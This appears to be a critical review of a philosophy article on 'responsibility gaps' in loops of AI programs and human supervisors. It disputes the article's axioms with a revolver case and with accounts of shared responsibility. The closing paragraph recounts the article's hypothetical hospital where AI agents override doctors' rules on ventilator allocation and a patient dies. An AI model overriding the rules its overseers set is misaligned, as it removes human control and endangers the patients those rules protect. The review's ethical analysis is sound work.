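The second axiom limits each share to at most 1 − *a*, so *n* members can together bear at most *n*(1 − *a*). The fourth requires their shares to total 1, which is impossible when *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, or about 0.67 for a loop of three. In the hospital example, the treatment program scores 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175, well below the limit. In an imaginary trading firm, the lowest score is 0.62, just below it. If that score rose to 0.70, each of the three members could bear at most 0.3, and a tenth of the responsibility would belong to nobody.

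The result assumes that each program's behaviour is a mixture of what its supervisor would do and what it does on its own information, although the authors show that a rough approximation is enough. It also assumes that the loop settles into a stable pattern and that anyone who affects an outcome can foresee it to some extent. The theorem held for all 3,000 randomly generated groups the authors tried, but they say this checks only the consistency of the model, not whether real systems resemble it.

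A sceptic about gaps would do better to question the axioms. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, who dies. He could foresee the death with a probability of only one in six, so the second axiom limits his share of the responsibility to a sixth, and nobody else is there to take the rest. The second and fourth axioms therefore conflict even in a case with one person, no machine and no loop. The authors avoid this conflict below their limit by assuming that the contributors' foresight adds up to at least 1, which is not true of the man with the revolver. It is more natural to say that he is fully responsible for the death because he knowingly ran such a risk, and few people would conclude that five sixths of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

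The fourth axiom is doubtful too. Bhargava and Velasquez deny that a bad outcome creates a fixed amount of responsibility to hand out, and on Kiener's account two people can each be answerable for the whole of a crash. Treating responsibility as a fixed amount also implies that the trading firm could solve the problem by adding a fourth person to its loop of three, even if that person could foresee as little as the others, because the four could together bear up to 1.2. But adding such a person would not usually make a firm more accountable.

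Tibebu and Shemtaga concede that the impossibility "dissolves entirely" if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. They associate this idea with traditions such as Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, but Western courts also hold companies responsible as groups.

The model also leaves out the people who would interest a court most. It applies to outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect, and it takes the loop as given, so in the model, whoever decided to connect the programs has no effect on what they do. The article begins with a hospital where AI agents reallocate ventilators, overriding the doctors' rules about who should have one, and a patient dies. According to the article, the doctor did not make the decision and the developer could not have foreseen this particular death. But somebody at the hospital let the programs override those rules, which were there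 to stop patients from dying for lack of a ventilator.
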